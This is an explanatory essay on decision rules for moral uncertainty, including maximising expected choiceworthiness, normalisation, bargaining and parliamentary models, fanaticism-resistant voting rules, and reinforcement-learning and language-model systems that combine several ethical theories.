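Each column uses its own theory's units, and no step of the argument requires comparing columns. With only two options, range and variance normalisation both favour the option with more credence behind it, so Leila accepts all three projects. She ends up with as much happiness as before, 8 more units of suffering and a serious violation of someone's rights. Rejecting all three would have been better by 8 on each theory.

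My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the theory one finds most likely, cannot go wrong in this way while credences stay fixed, because the series of choices it recommends is always best according to the favourite theory. In Gustafsson's own example, credences therefore change. Suppose someone has equal credence in classical and negative utilitarianism and is about to read a new argument, which is equally likely to support either theory and will raise her credence in the one it supports to 60%. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a partisan option, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other.

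My Favourite Theory recommends the partisan option whichever theory the argument supports. But if classical utilitarianism is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it (0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5). The partisan policy is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, less than the 4 she could have had for certain. By the same calculation, the policy is also worth 3.4 on negative utilitarianism. Range and variance normalisation fail in the same way, since each choice has only two options. Gustafsson adds a longer version in which the stakes do not depend on which theory the argument supports.

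### Planning the whole series

Leila could avoid the mistake by normalising over complete plans. Three yes-or-no choices make eight plans, and on each theory the best plan is worth 2 and the worst −10. The theories also have equal variances, so both rules leave the numbers in the table as they are. Accepting any one project then changes expected choiceworthiness by (1 + 1 − 10) / 3, or about −2.7, so she should reject all three.

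Any fixed set of exchange rates would also stop her from accepting all three, because a plan that is worse on every theory has a lower weighted sum whatever the weights are. MEC therefore escapes the objection as long as the rates stay the same. Gustafsson doubts that any rates are correct, but thinks MEC might still be the best approach because it avoids this problem.

Normalising over plans has its own drawback. Suppose Leila has rejected the first two projects and now faces the third. She should accept it if it were the only choice she ever had to make, but she should reject it because it comes at the end of a series, even though the first two projects can no longer affect anything. This violates the principle that options that are no longer available should not matter, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. He also sees no reason why the start of the series should have special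 status later.

Broad variance normalisation keeps the rates fixed by relying on a fundamental prior, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on her starting credences.

### A donor with 10% credence in negative utilitarianism

A donor seems able to avoid comparing the theories by giving some money to each theory's preferred cause. Suppose she has 10% credence in strict negative utilitarianism and 90% in classical utilitarianism. Like the foundation in the first example, she can spend her budget on music festivals (30 units of happiness) or pain clinics (10 units of suffering removed), but she can also split it between them. Assume that half the money always does half as much good.

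| Method | Share for the clinics |
|---|---|
| MEC, shared suffering unit | 0% |
| MEC, shared happiness unit (weak theory, X = 100) | 100% |
| MEC, equal ranges or variances over the possible splits | 0% |
| My Favourite Theory | 0% |
| Proportional split | 10% |

The break-even credences for the three versions of MEC are 67%, 2% and 50%. MEC gives everything to one cause because each dollar moved from the festivals to the clinics changes the expected total by the same amount, so if it is worth moving one dollar, it is worth moving them all. She would have a reason to divide the money if each extra dollar did less good than the last.

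My Favourite Theory's recommendation depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the favourite, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. If the donor's 90% credence in classical utilitarianism were split the same way, negative utilitarianism would become her favourite theory and the clinics would get everything, even if all ten classical versions favoured the festivals.

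The proportional split avoids both problems. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it intuitively attractive and say that Open Philanthropy's donations appear to follow something like it. But they show that it can waste money when one cause undoes another. Their example is Jane, who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people harms them. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Both theories would prefer her to give everything to a charity that distributes malaria nets, although neither ranks it first.

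### Bargaining between theories

Jane's problem looks like a failed negotiation, and several philosophers have suggested treating moral uncertainty as a negotiation between theories. Bostrom (2009) proposed a "Parliamentary Model", which he called a kind of metaphor, and Tomasik favours a similar approach on Reducing Suffering. Newberry and Ord's version gives each theory delegates in proportion to its credence. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so they have reason to make deals with even a small party.

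Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the metaphor with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. With two theories, the best option A is the one that maximises

(CW₁(A) − CW₁(d))^C₁ × (CW₂(A) − CW₂(d))^C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the credences and d is the *disagreement point*, meaning what happens if the negotiators reach no deal. The formula considers only options that are at least as good as d on both theories.

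Let x be the clinics' share of the donor's budget, and suppose that without a deal each theory gets its worst result. Classical utilitarianism values a split at 30 − 20x, which is 20(1 − x) better than its worst result of 10. Strict negative utilitarianism values the split at 10x, and its worst result is 0. The product is

(20(1 − x))^0.9 × (10x)^0.1

which is 0 if either cause gets everything, about 9.3 for an even split, and highest, at about 13.5, when x is 0.1. Bargaining therefore agrees with the proportional split here.

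No common unit is necessary, because multiplying one theory's values by a constant multiplies the product by the same factor for every option. How one counts theories does not matter either, because dividing a credence among identical copies of a theory leaves the product unchanged.

### If the negotiators reach no deal

The 10% share depends on the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no uniquely compelling way to choose one. The next table applies their formula to the donor's budget using several disagreement points.

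| Without a deal | Share for the clinics |
|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst result | 10% |
| A lottery gives the whole budget to the festivals (90%) or the clinics (10%) | 10% |
| The donor keeps the money and nothing happens | 15% |
| As above, and the loss of existing concerts destroys 70 units of happiness | 50% |
| As above, but the loss is 170 units | 100% |

If the donor would otherwise keep the money, the classical negotiator has more to lose, because classical utilitarians value the clinics as well as the festivals. Negative utilitarians gain nothing from the festivals, so their negotiator can hold out for a better deal. Losing concerts would weaken the classical side further, since strict negative utilitarians wouldn't mind.

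Attitudes to risk also affect the split. In an example from Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. With a lottery as the disagreement point, global health gets 60% of the money if both theories are risk-neutral. If the first theory is risk-averse, and values a share of the money at its square root, global health gets only 50%, because that theory's negotiator will give up some money to avoid the lottery. If the disagreement point is instead each theory's worst result, global health gets 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because it is risk-averse.

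*Wheeling and dealing*, by Kaczmarek and colleagues, develops an idea from Plant (2022). It sets the disagreement point by treating the negotiators as owners. Each owns a share of the budget equal to the credence in the theory they represent, and can spend it alone or make a deal. Without a deal, the budget is therefore split in proportion to the credences. The formula multiplies the two gains without using the credences as exponents, because they have already determined each negotiator's share.

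The owners have nothing to trade when festivals and clinics are the only options. Suppose the donor could also fund hospice concerts, which would create 21 units of happiness and remove 8 units of suffering if they got the whole budget.

| Use of the budget | Classical | Strict negative |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | 28 | 1 |
| All to festivals | 30 | 0 |
| All to clinics | 10 | 10 |
| All to hospice concerts | 29 | 8 |

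Both owners gain by pooling their money for the hospice concerts, and no mixture gives a higher product. Under MEC, this compromise narrowly loses on both shared units. With a shared suffering unit, the festivals score 27 and the concerts 26.9. With a shared happiness unit and a weak theory where X = 100, the clinics score 109 and the concerts 108.2.

Newberry and Ord argue that MEC generally struggles to find compromises. This is true of mediocre compromises, but MEC is better at finding good ones than these two results suggest. If we multiply the strict theory's values by k, MEC chooses the hospice concerts for any k between about 1.1 and 86.

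The owners can also make a deal in Jane's case. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that spending everything on fertility is worth 10 on total utilitarianism and −10 on anti-natalism, that spending it all on contraception is worth the reverse, and that spending it all on malaria nets is worth 3 on both. At equal credences, the owners would agree to spend everything on nets. If Jane's credence in anti-natalism were only 10%, the proportional split would be worth 8 on total utilitarianism and −8 on anti-natalism. The owners would then agree to spend about 78% on fertility, 22% on nets and nothing on contraception, which is worth about 8.5 on total utilitarianism and −7.1 on anti-natalism.

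### Protection from large numbers

If the disagreement point reflects only the credences, bargaining partly protects a low-credence negative utilitarianism from swamping and partly protects other theories from its fanaticism. The clinics would still get 10% if the donor came to think that happiness mattered a million times as much on the classical theory, or that suffering mattered a million times as much on the negative one. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this resistance to fanaticism as an advantage, but Baker's complaint about normalisation, that it ignores how much is at stake, could also be made against bargaining.

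Nash's formula can't include a lexical theory, because it needs each theory to rank gambles by the expected value of ordinary numbers. Lloyd, who also treats the theories as owners, avoids this restriction by using only each theory's ranking of the possible deals. He scores a deal on each theory by the share of acceptable deals that are no better on that theory, then picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. A donor with 10% credence in lexical negative utilitarianism could then spend a tenth of her money on preventing torture, and would not have to spend the rest on it even if the theory gave it infinite value.

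Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different worry about Nash's formula. In the donor's case, it treats a 90–10 split as just as good as a lottery that gives the festivals a 90% chance of the whole budget and the clinics a 10% chance. They doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be equally happy with the lottery, so the formula may not capture why those people like splitting.

### Deals across several choices

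If Leila considers her three projects separately, bargaining still leaves her with an expected loss of about 5.3 on each theory. With each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, Nash's formula gives every project a two-thirds chance of acceptance. If she considers all three together, the formula's solution is to reject them all. In a parliament, the delegates could reach the same result by trading votes, with each party agreeing to oppose the projects that the others find terrible.

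Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how one groups decisions the problem of small worlds. Their example is Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give a million dollars to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. Total utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. A coin toss settles each decision if they are taken separately, but taking them together allows an obvious compromise, in which Jenny kills nobody and gives the money to prevent extinction.

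Under the compromise, Jenny follows each theory on the issue that matters more by that theory's own standards, so bargaining can respond to stakes without a common unit. But she has to know which decisions to group. Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma for the parliament. Deciding one issue at a time can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory, while settling a lifetime of decisions at once is impossibly complex.

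Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest grouping together all the choices a person can make now. Jenny can easily settle both of her questions at once, but nobody can choose a complete plan for the rest of their life. This limit is sensible, though it doesn't help someone like Leila if she learns of each project only after deciding on the one before.

Lloyd lets the owners make contracts about the future. Suppose a donor with equal credence in two theories receives 100 units of money now and another 100 later. One cause, available only now, is worth 10 per unit on the first theory and 1 on the second. Another, available only later, is worth 1 on the first and 10 on the second. A third is always available and worth 2 on both. If each owner spends half the money each time on the available cause that is best on their theory, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If they agree to spend everything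 on the first cause now and on the second later, the result is worth 1,100 on both.

If the donor's credences change, Lloyd's contracts have her work out what the owners would have agreed to under her new credences, so she isn't bound by beliefs she has given up. But what she should do with the second 100 units still depends on options she had for the first, so Gustafsson's complaint about separability applies here too.

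In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC, partly because of the problem of small worlds. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than MEC with a rule such as equal variances.

### Whether a future exists at all

Some choices cannot be divided like a budget. Suppose someone with 10% credence in negative utilitarianism must decide whether to create the large future from the earlier examples, which is worth 900 on classical utilitarianism and −100 on the strict negative theory. They should create it under My Favourite Theory, and also under MEC with a shared suffering unit. Under MEC with a shared happiness unit and X = 100, they should not, because their credence is above the break-even credence of 1/11, which is the same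 as it was for Jim's life.

If each theory's worst result is the disagreement point, Nash's formula recommends a lottery with a 90% chance of the future and a 10% chance of nothing. Many people would be appalled to leave the existence of a future to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about a smaller case, in which someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One of the three finds it plausible to push him with a 10% chance, and another finds this "wildly unattractive".

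They therefore offer a second version, in which the negotiators bargain as if there would be a lottery, but the person then chooses the likeliest option. That option is for the future to exist, so the 10% credence in negative utilitarianism makes no difference. Trading this decision for others would hardly help, since under both theories it may be far more important than anything else the person will ever decide.

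The credence can still make a difference if a more careful version of the future is also available. Suppose this version would have 880 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, making it worth 860 on the classical theory and −20 on the negative one. The lottery is worth 810 and −90 respectively, so both negotiators prefer the careful future, and Nash's formula selects it with certainty. MEC with a shared suffering unit would choose the original future, by 800 to 772. Bargaining thus gives negative utilitarianism more influence than MEC does over how much suffering the future contains, without risking the loss of that future.

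This result also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose it is whatever would happen without a deal. If the original future would come about anyway, the classical negotiator already has the best available result and will reject the careful version, so negative utilitarianism has no influence at any credence short of certainty. If no future would come about, the negative utilitarian negotiator already has the best possible result and will reject every future that contains any suffering, so even a credence of one in a million in strict negative utilitarianism is enough to prevent the future from existing.

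## Learning agents given several moral theories

Leila and the donor each make a handful of decisions, but a software agent may make thousands, most of them tiny. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions that bring as much reward as possible. An engineer who was certain of one moral theory could use the choiceworthiness it assigns to each action as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built agents for engineers who are uncertain which theory is right.

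The simplest method is to use expected choiceworthiness as the reward, so that ordinary training produces an agent that follows MEC. But the agent's behaviour depends on the units chosen for each theory. In Ecoffet and Lehman's version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian reward is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological reward is −1 for diverting the trolley, because the agent then causes the harm, and 0 for doing nothing. If X is 5, MEC diverts the trolley whenever the credence in deontology is below 80%. Writing the same deontological theory with −10 instead of −1 lowers that threshold to 29%. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions and found that the rescaling strongly affected the agents' behaviour.

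### Voting with a budget

Their first alternative, Nash voting, gives each theory a sub-agent with a fixed budget of votes. At every step the sub-agents vote for or against each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Each sub-agent learns to spend its votes in whatever way best serves its own theory. (The method takes its name from the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and doesn't use Nash's bargaining formula.)

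Voting does not require a common unit, but the trained agents had two faults. One appeared in the trolley problem, where the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both sub-agents used all their votes on the only decision they would face. When each episode contained two trolley problems, and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first, the sub-agents learned to save votes if the first mattered little.

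The other fault was a failure to compromise. In a second environment, the agent could also push a large man in front of the trolley.

| Action | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

With a large X and similar credences, diverting the trolley looks like a good compromise, but Nash voting essentially never chose it because the sub-agent with more credence could always force through its favourite. Training was also often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they didn't test this, that a sub-agent might learn to create emergencies for its rivals so that they use up their votes.

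### Variance over many steps

The second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by making each theory's votes match its preferences. It adapts variance normalisation to an agent whose choices affect the situations it faces later.

For each theory i, the agent learns a number Qᵢ(s, a) for every situation s and action a. This is the total choiceworthiness that theory i assigns to everything that will follow if the agent takes action a now and sticks to its compromise policy afterwards. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of these numbers over the actions available in s. The variance is then

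σᵢ² = average over situations of [average over actions of (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²]

where the situations are those the agent meets under its policy. In each situation the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted sum of (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ.

The value each theory assigns to an action should be calculated on the assumption that the agent sticks to its compromise policy. In one environment a guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Q-learning, a standard training method, calculates the utilitarian value of lying as if the agent would then do whatever utilitarianism recommends. The agent therefore often told the lie, but utilitarianism was then outvoted on the push, and the agent let the trolley run on. Lying without pushing is worse than doing nothing according to deontology, and no better according to utilitarianism. Ecoffet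 and Lehman avoided the problem by having the agent learn from the actions it would actually take.

Because the method averages the variance over many situations, it lets one decision matter more than another. During training, X varied between 1 and 10. If we simplify the environment to a single choice between diverting the trolley and doing nothing, we can calculate the credence in deontology below which the agent diverts the trolley. Normalising each decision separately would make this threshold 50% for every X above 1. The next table gives the thresholds when the variance is averaged over all values of X, and shows what happens if the agent can also trigger a "doomsday", worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology.

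| People on the track | Threshold without the doomsday option | Threshold with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 43% | 11% |
| 10 | 63% | 22% |

No theory favours the doomsday option and the agent never chooses it, yet including it makes the agent much less willing to divert the trolley. The option multiplies the utilitarian standard deviation by about 54 and the deontological one by only 9. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents showed the same shift. A terrible option can reduce the influence of the theory with the longer tail of bad outcomes, as the dystopia did in the planner's case. Deleting options that every theory rejects would help here, but a third theory with a tiny credence that favoured the doomsday option would bring the option back.

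Ecoffet and Lehman also derive variance voting from Nash voting. Suppose that votes must be proportional to a theory's preferences, that each vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size, and that the sequence of situations is fixed. A sub-agent that uses its whole budget will then divide its preferences by the standard deviation defined above. This is another argument for variance normalisation, but a fixed sequence is a strong assumption, since an agent's choices usually affect which situations it faces.

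They can also prevent the method from settling on a policy. In one example from the paper, two theories are equally likely and the agent's first action leads to one of two situations. Whichever action the agent currently favours leads to a situation that raises the variance of the theory supporting that action. That theory loses influence, so the agent switches to the other action, and the same process makes it switch back. Choosing between the actions at random with equal odds would be stable, but variance voting always picks a single action.

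All these environments are small grids, and each variant was trained only once, so the results illustrate how the methods work but don't show how reliable they are.

### An agent with 5% credence in a suffering-only reward

The utilitarian reward in these experiments counts only harm. Nobody in the trolley environments can become happier, so the reward could represent either classical or strict negative utilitarianism. The experiments always pair it with a form of deontology, so they don't test an agent that is unsure whether happiness counts, but we can work out what such an agent would do in a simple case.

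Suppose an agent runs a holiday camp and decides each day whether to hold or cancel an event. Its choices have no effect on later days. The agent has 95% credence in classical utilitarianism and 5% in the strict negative theory. On some days the event is an endurance race, which would add 12 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Holding the race is worth 2 on the classical theory and −10 on the negative one.

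First, suppose the engineer adds the two rewards in whatever units the software uses. If the suffering-only reward comes from a log kept in minutes of mild discomfort, but the other reward is measured in hours, the race is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 600 = −28.1. The agent cancels it, and would do so at any credence in the negative theory above about 0.3%. If both rewards are measured in hours, the race is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4, so the agent holds it. It would cancel the race only if its credence in the negative theory were above about 17%.

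Under variance voting, the log's units make no difference, but the events on other days do. Suppose that on some days there is a concert, which adds 40 units of happiness and no suffering. On others there is an accident at the lake, and the agent can prevent 100 units of suffering by sending help. With two options, a theory's variance on a given day is the square of half the difference between the values it assigns them. To find the conversion rate k, we therefore divide the average squared difference on the classical theory by the average on the negative theory, then take the square root. For equal numbers of races and concerts, the average is (4 + 1,600) / 2 = 802 on the classical theory and (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 on the negative theory, so k is √(802/50), or about 4.

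| Days used to estimate the variance | k | Break-even credence | Race at 5% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races only | 0.2 | 50% | held |
| Half races, half concerts | 4.0 | 4.8% | cancelled |
| 10% races, 90% concerts | 12 | 1.6% | cancelled |
| 1% accidents, the rest half races and half concerts | 2.4 | 7.6% | held |
| A third of each | 1.1 | 16% | held |

The race, the theories and the credences are the same in every row. Concerts increase the negative theory's influence on race days because they spread out the classical theory's values without changing the negative theory's. Accidents reduce that influence, even though both theories recommend sending help. One accident in a hundred days is enough to reverse the decision about the race.

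This again depends on a measure, but here the agent's own policy partly determines the measure. If the camp put a fence around the lake and accidents stopped, the agent would begin to cancel races that it used to hold, although the fence does not affect those races. An engineer could avoid this by estimating the variances once, on a fixed set of situations, but would then have to decide how many concerts and accidents the set should contain.

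### Fanaticism as a problem of voting

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, assume that the theories already share a scale and ask how to keep an unlikely theory from dominating the decision. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to save people in only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has a 50% chance of containing four residents. The robot has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory that requires it to save the person it can see and scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the right room comes out ahead even though only the theory with 1% credence favors it.

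To define fanaticism, they treat theories as voters whose votes count in proportion to their credences. A group of theories is *dominant* if it would produce the same final ranking of options on its own as all the theories do together, while the remaining theories on their own would produce a different one. A rule is *fanatical* at a credence of, say, 10% if, for any theories and options, one can add new theories that are dominant despite having a total credence of at most 10%. It is *Pascalian* if this is true at every credence, however small. The condition must hold for all theories and options because an unlikely theory may reasonably break a tie between evenly matched rivals.

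They prove that MEC is Pascalian, as is maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest. They propose replacing them with either the trimmed mean or the highest median. The trimmed mean drops the theories that give an option its lowest and highest scores, up to a chosen total credence at each end, such as 10%, and averages the rest. It is fanatical at any credence above the chosen one, but not at or below it. The highest median picks the option with the best credence-weighted median score, and isn't fanatical at any credence below 50%. Both rules send the robot to the left room.

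For someone torn only between classical and negative utilitarianism, choosing the option with the highest median is the same as following the more likely theory. The 10% trimmed mean gives negative utilitarianism no weight up to a credence of 10%, then abruptly becomes MEC. If negative utilitarianism scored a future at −10³⁰, that score would have no effect on the choice at 10% credence but would determine it at 11%. The authors accept that resisting fanaticism makes a rule less sensitive to stakes, and suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

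The median requires the theories to share a zero as well as a unit, while MEC requires only a common unit. Suppose three equally likely theories score one option at 5, 0 and 1, and another at 4, 3 and 0. The second option wins, with a median of 3 against 1. If we add 10 to both of the third theory's scores, its preference is unchanged, but the first option now wins by 5 to 4. The addition doesn't affect MEC's choice, because it raises both options' expected scores equally.

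A later paper, *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), has the same difficulty. It lets the credence in a theory vary from option to option. For example, utilitarianism should have less weight in evaluating a room if the robot can't reliably predict what will follow from entering it. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC can then choose an option that is worse according to every theory. In their example, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under one form of utilitarianism, and 4 and 3 under another. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room's expected score is 2.2 and the right room's is 2.61, so the robot goes right.

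They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. But the result depends on where each theory places its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, the left room gets 1 and the right room 0. Because the verdict changes with an arbitrary constant, it is a weak reason to choose what every theory rejects. Both papers prove theorems and report no experiments.

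### Combining models of ethical theories

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, applied MEC with variance normalisation to language models. They trained three copies of a model on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, weighted them equally, and tested the combination on everyday moral judgments.

| Model | Agreement with commonsense labels |
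|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Deontological | 71.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| Combined by MEC | 82.3% |

Combining several imperfect models often improves accuracy whatever the models represent, so the gain is weak evidence for MEC as a theory of moral uncertainty. The utilitarian examples also came from crowdworkers who rated how well things were going for the person in the sentence, not for everyone affected. In a second test, three doctoral students in philosophy judged the system's answers on 16 pairs of sentences. They agreed with 14 of its answers and 13 of those from Delphi, a model trained directly on commonsense judgments. None thought either system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

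Takeshita and colleagues calculated each theory's variance over the options at hand. This is the narrow version of variance normalisation, so with two options and equal credences, MEC becomes a majority vote that ignores the stakes. The test sentences included no moral dilemmas, where the stakes would matter most.

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a language model to supply the moral part of an agent's reward. The model estimates how likely each action is to be best from each of five moral viewpoints (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice). They merge these estimates with a formula borrowed from methods for combining readings from different sensors. They tested the approach on two simple tasks. In one, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies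 and avoid waking sleeping ones. In the other, a car has to rescue elderly people stuck in traffic without hitting other cars. The formula mostly did better on the moral goals than a majority vote, the mean or the highest estimate, but it did not do better at keeping the car in its lane.

The formula uses the probability that an action is best, not how much better it is, so it isn't MEC. It also reduces the weight of a viewpoint that conflicts with the rest. That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but if one of the viewpoints were strict negative utilitarianism, it would lose influence in exactly the decisions where it disagreed with the others.

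*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning method that ranks moral theories, allowing ties, instead of assigning them credences. The method looks for the plan least likely to end in justified regret, meaning an outcome that violates a theory when another plan had a lower chance of violating it. In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take his neighbour's. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, but a 25% chance that the neighbour dies. A ranking needs no exchange rate between theories, but it can't represent a 5% credence in negative utilitarianism. An engineer could only place negative utilitarianism above, below or level with each of the other theories.

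Neither Takeshita and colleagues nor Dubey and colleagues include a theory on which only suffering counts. In Kolker and colleagues' example, the utilitarian scores count only deaths, so, like the trolley rewards, they don't distinguish negative from classical utilitarianism.

### Language models

Research on language models often uses "moral uncertainty" in another sense. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) gave 32 open models thousands of dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between the two possible answers. Confidence varied more from model to model than from one type of dilemma to another. They then made the models less certain by randomly switching off 10% of the connections in one part of the network. This moved 24 of the 32 models closer to the preferences people had expressed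 in a large survey and seven further away. For Llama 3 70B, the distance from those preferences fell from 0.686 to 0.522.

An even split between two answers is different from 50% credence in each of two moral theories. A model might be split because it misunderstood the question, and a person with equal credence in two theories could still be sure what to do if both recommended the same action.

*MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow one chosen moral theory at a time. On dilemmas unlike those used in training, a model's score for following deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not improve on the initial score of 0.586. When the target was utilitarianism, the scores for the other two theories fell almost to zero, so the training replaced one outlook with another instead of balancing them. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted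 Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) does combine judgments, but they come from four or five language models, and it leaves open what would make one consensus better than another. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing tests for focusing on whether a model's verdicts match people's, which may reveal little about its moral reasoning.

Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude, in which it hopes that the model will show good judgment "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". It also recommends "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" over a fixed ethical framework, in a sentence that rickmossart quotes in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*. Anthropic concedes, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that its approach is "not fully neutral" between ethical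 positions.

OpenAI puts more weight on who may give the model instructions. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour) and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

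These statements describe intended behaviour and don't imply that Claude or ChatGPT assigns credences to moral theories or computes expected choiceworthiness. A model could express well-calibrated doubt about whether happiness can outweigh suffering without containing any number that corresponds to k.
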